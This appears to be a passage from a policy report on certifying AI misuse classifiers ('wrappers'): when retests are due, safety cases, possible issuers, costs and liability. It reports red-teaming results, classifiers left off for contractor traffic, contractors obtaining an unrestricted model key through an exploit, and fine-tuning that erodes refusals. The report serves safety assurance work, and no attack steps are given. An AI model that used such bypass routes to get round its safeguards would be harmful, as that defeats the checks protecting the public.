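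| Expert attacks | Ten teams with 40 hours each; three got through, the fastest after 22 hours |
| Events that force a retest | A change to the classifier, either model, the settings or the types of output; a newly published bypass |
| Expiry | 12 months, or 6 months for the expert attacks |

The harmful replies came from a version of Model M that its developer had trained to answer every request. The harmless questions were all about computer security, because questions about recipes would have made the false positive rate look much lower. The certificate measures the expert attacks in hours rather than requiring that they all fail. Hardly any wrapper would meet that requirement, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests.

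Existing schemes differ widely on how long a certificate lasts. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) make AI safety certificates valid for three years, with a check of the product every year. Under AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents, a certificate lasts 12 months and depends on new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Three years seems far too long for a classifier, given that Anthropic replaced two of Fable 5's classifiers within nine weeks.

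### A fine-tune, then a new generation

In March, the customer has Model M 4.0 fine-tuned on 20,000 customer service conversations. The developer applies the same training to the version that answers everything, and the laboratory collects 1,500 harmful replies from it. The classifier misses 6 of them, again 0.4%, with an upper bound of 0.8%. It also blocks 16 of 1,500 harmless questions, which is within the limit.

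The laboratory then repeats the two quick tests of the model. The hacking score has risen from 41% to 42%, and the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 92%, so the certificate still applies. If the refusal rate had fallen to 60%, the certificate would have lapsed even if the classifier was just as accurate. Such a fall could easily happen, since 100 harmless examples were enough to ruin Llama 2's refusals.

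Developers' own policies can be more lenient. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI companies change their safety frameworks, points to a footnote in OpenAI's framework. Under that footnote, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises from a model below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This may be reasonable for a model too weak to do much damage, but it would be a poor rule for a wrapper certificate, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals without adding any ability.

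In September, the developer releases Model M 5.0, which scores 68% on the hacking test. The certificate stops applying as soon as the customer installs the new model, so nobody has to decide whether the update is minor. Experts first review the labels on the test requests, because the new model writes working attacks where the old one gave generic advice. The classifier then misses 75 of 3,000 harmful replies, or 2.5%, mostly attacks that the model has spread over several files. The supplier has to retrain the classifier, and the laboratory has to test version 2.4 from the beginning.

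| | Fine-tuned Model M 4.0 | Model M 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on test requests | Still valid | Experts review them |
| Miss rate | 1,500 new replies | 3,000 new replies, for each version of the classifier |
| False positives | 1,500 harmless questions | 3,000 harmless questions |
| Fallback model | Old result stands | New test on the newly dangerous requests |
| Expert attacks | Old result stands until it expires | Ten new attempts |

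The certificate saves the customer a lot of work after the fine-tune. For the new model generation, the laboratory can reuse its test requests and its notes on earlier attacks, but hardly any of its results.

### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

The specimen does not state which traffic the wrapper runs on, and Anthropic's experience shows why it should. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from a risk report that Anthropic published in August.

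The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never went through any review process. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. The company said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report on Webull. That is fairly reassuring, though Sonnet 5 was acting as a classifier and can miss risky conversations.

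No laboratory test could have revealed this gap, because the fault was not in the classifiers. Let c be the share of harmful output that passes through the classifier, and m its miss rate on that share. Then

overall miss rate = c × m + (1 − c).

Suppose the classifier has the specimen's miss rate of 0.4%, but 2% of harmful output takes a route that skips it. The overall miss rate is then 0.98 × 0.4% + 2%, or about 2.4%, six times the certified figure.

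Anthropic worries that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right worry. He writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak. The same report describes a few contractors who used an exploit to obtain an access key for Claude Mythos Preview and held unrestricted conversations with it.

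A certificate therefore has to list every route to the model, including staff tools and contractors' platforms, and give a reason for each exemption. The operator can easily check the list by sending a daily test request down each route that the classifier is sure to block. This test would have exposed Anthropic's gap on the first day if an unblocked request had set off an alarm. The gap lasted eleven months even though red-teamers were already sending dangerous biology requests through the contractors' platforms.

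Anthropic has since taken steps that would help. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator with such access could check the routes as well as the classifier.

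### Changing one part of a safety case

A certificate lists results, while a safety case explains why they are good enough. Clymer and colleagues arrange theirs as a tree. The top claim is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain risk above a set limit, and it rests on narrower claims such as these:

- The assistant can add substantially to the risk in only one way, by helping novices along a known path.
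- The test requests resemble what those novices would ask for.
- The hired attackers are more skilled than the novices, on average.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

When one part of the system changes, the developer has to revisit only the claims that depend on it. Clymer and colleagues show how this could work for account bans, which they test separately. In the main test, attackers keep their accounts, but the testers tell them when they would have been banned and add time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

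Suppose the attackers need 60 hours in the main test and would have lost ten accounts, and each new account takes 4 hours to set up. Getting past the safeguards takes 60 + 10 × 4 = 100 hours. If the company later switches to a simpler identity check that takes attackers 1 hour, the total falls to 70. If its safety case requires 80 hours, the company can tell without repeating the main test that the case has failed. The total is only approximate, because attackers who lose little from a ban will take more risks and lose more accounts.

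Changing the base model means rechecking nearly all the other claims. The new model may be able to cause harm in new ways, and the attackers have to start again. The result for the identity checks still holds, since it doesn't depend on the model.

Anthropic's gap bears on the last claim in the list, that safeguards will stay in place. As evidence for this claim, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's procedures and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove the safeguards. The flag was an accident inside the company, so a better safety case would also cite daily tests of every route.

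It is less clear when a developer must update its case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed this among the open research questions. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous testing and a one-month deadline for corrections. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough, but it would be too slow for an attack that takes days. Companies may also prefer looser wording. *Silent Revision* records a commitment that changed from a safety case that "will be updated through red-teaming" to one that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

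Software could do part of the job. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim. The record contains the property, the measure, the result, the evidence and the conditions, and a digital fingerprint ties it to one file. If a customer swapped Model M 4.0 for another version, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system could block the release.

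Combining records is harder than matching them. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and the pair receives the lower score as a cautious estimate. That estimate may still be too high. If each score is the share of attacked inputs that a model gets right, the two models may both be right on only 40% of those inputs and disagree on the rest. If a tied vote counts as a failure, the pair's score is then 0.4. A scheme for wrappers would need separate rules for parts that back each other up and parts that must all work.

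### Who could issue it

Government institutes have the most relevant skills. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI as outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Both institutes have tested models together with their safeguards, as CAISI did with Fable 5. But they report findings rather than issue certificates, and neither has published a pass mark for a wrapper.

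METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI models and also examines developers' arguments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer of a wrapper's safety case would need similar access.

EU notified bodies certify regulated products with the AI inside them, and their designations have no code for a wrapper.

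UL Solutions, a large American testing company, comes closest to certifying a component. Its AI safety certificate covers "software or other digital product", which could presumably be a classifier, and explicitly excludes any other product that incorporates the certified one. The customer must report every change, UL Solutions decides whether to reassess the product, and an unreported change ends the certificate. These are sensible terms for a wrapper. However, UL Solutions alone chooses the requirements and may write its own where none exist, so a buyer must read the assessment report to learn what the certificate means.

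UL Solutions also certifies organisations. Its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) cover the procedures a company uses to manage its AI, and ISO (2025) has published rules for the bodies that issue such certificates. An audit of this kind might have examined who could grant an exemption from Anthropic's classifiers, but it wouldn't measure a miss rate.

AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent and some of the procedures around it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's team helps the customer close any gaps and then tests the system in production. The auditor then reviews the evidence. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 attack scenarios, with quarterly updates.

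Testing in production is an advantage because it can expose a classifier that isn't running. But the harms tested are mostly those that worry a business with a customer service agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists safeguards against angry responses, high-risk advice and offensive content, for example. A company could pass these tests without learning much about how its wrapper handles malware or pathogens.

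Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, criticizes AIUC for writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict about failures it would have to pay for, such as a wrong refund, but a weaker reason where the damage could far exceed what any policy would cover.

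| Issuer | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | A model with its safeguards | Test findings |
| EU notified bodies | A regulated product, including its AI | Certificate for the product |
| UL Solutions, AI safety | A digital product, possibly a component | Three-year certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent in use, and some procedures | One-year certificate with quarterly tests |
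| Certifiers of AI management systems | An organisation | Certificate for its procedures |

None of them provides a sample certificate. The most workable arrangement is probably for a private laboratory to test the classifier and for a government institute, or similarly skilled evaluators, to attack the classifier and model as a combined system. A public body should set the limits, because a laboratory that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to keep them loose.

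### Savings, false assurance and liability

The main argument for separate certificates is reuse, and its strength depends on how much of the assessment cost can be shared. Suppose ten companies use the same classifier, and a full assessment costs each of them $250,000. If $200,000 of that goes to testing the classifier alone, sharing the result cuts the total from $2.5 million to $700,000. If only $50,000 does, and the rest goes to expert attacks on each combination of classifier and model, the total falls only to $2.05 million. The second case looks more realistic for a wrapper that has to resist skilled attackers. Small companies would still gain, since few of them could find or pay for specialist testers.

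Separate certificates could also speed up repairs. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and updates its classifiers every 24 hours. Under UL's terms, it would have to report a change every day. An AIUC-1 certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin, which is too long for a repair needed within a day. A wrapper certificate could avoid this by approving daily retraining in advance, like an FDA change control plan.

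Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", because attackers, models and uses change. This is a good argument against a certificate that nobody revisits, but a weaker one against a certificate that requires retests and expires.

False assurance is harder to prevent. The vendor decides which agent an AIUC-1 certificate covers, and Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. He advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, but a buyer who sees only a badge on a website is unlikely to ask.

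It is also unclear who should pay when a certified wrapper fails. UL's terms limit its liability to the fees and expenses the customer paid. If a customer paid $60,000 for a certificate and lost $5 million because the tests were careless, it could recover at most $60,000 from UL under those terms. The customer also remains responsible for its own product after certification.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants liability to fall on whoever is at fault. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his argument that obeying AI legislation should not in itself protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. A certificate could help a court apply that rule. If the customer had raised the specimen's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the customer would probably be at fault, and if the model's developer had broken a promise to announce updates,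 the developer would be. But a wrapper that works exactly as certified still lets through 0.4% of harmful replies, and the certificate wouldn't establish who bears that loss.

### When the classifiers decide whether a model ships

In November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic was still offering its existing models with misuse classifiers. The company therefore did not treat a wrapper it had approved for one generation of models as approved for the next, even though it had built both the wrapper and the models.

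Amodei's remark includes no miss rate for that standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or when they will be good enough. Anthropic also made the decision alone. Amodei has argued for binding rules since at least June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

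Until such a law exists, a developer that sets its own standard can lower it. According to *Silent Revision*, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and gave no explanation. A certificate from an independent body would at least make such a change visible, because the developer would have to apply for a new certificate or give up the old one.
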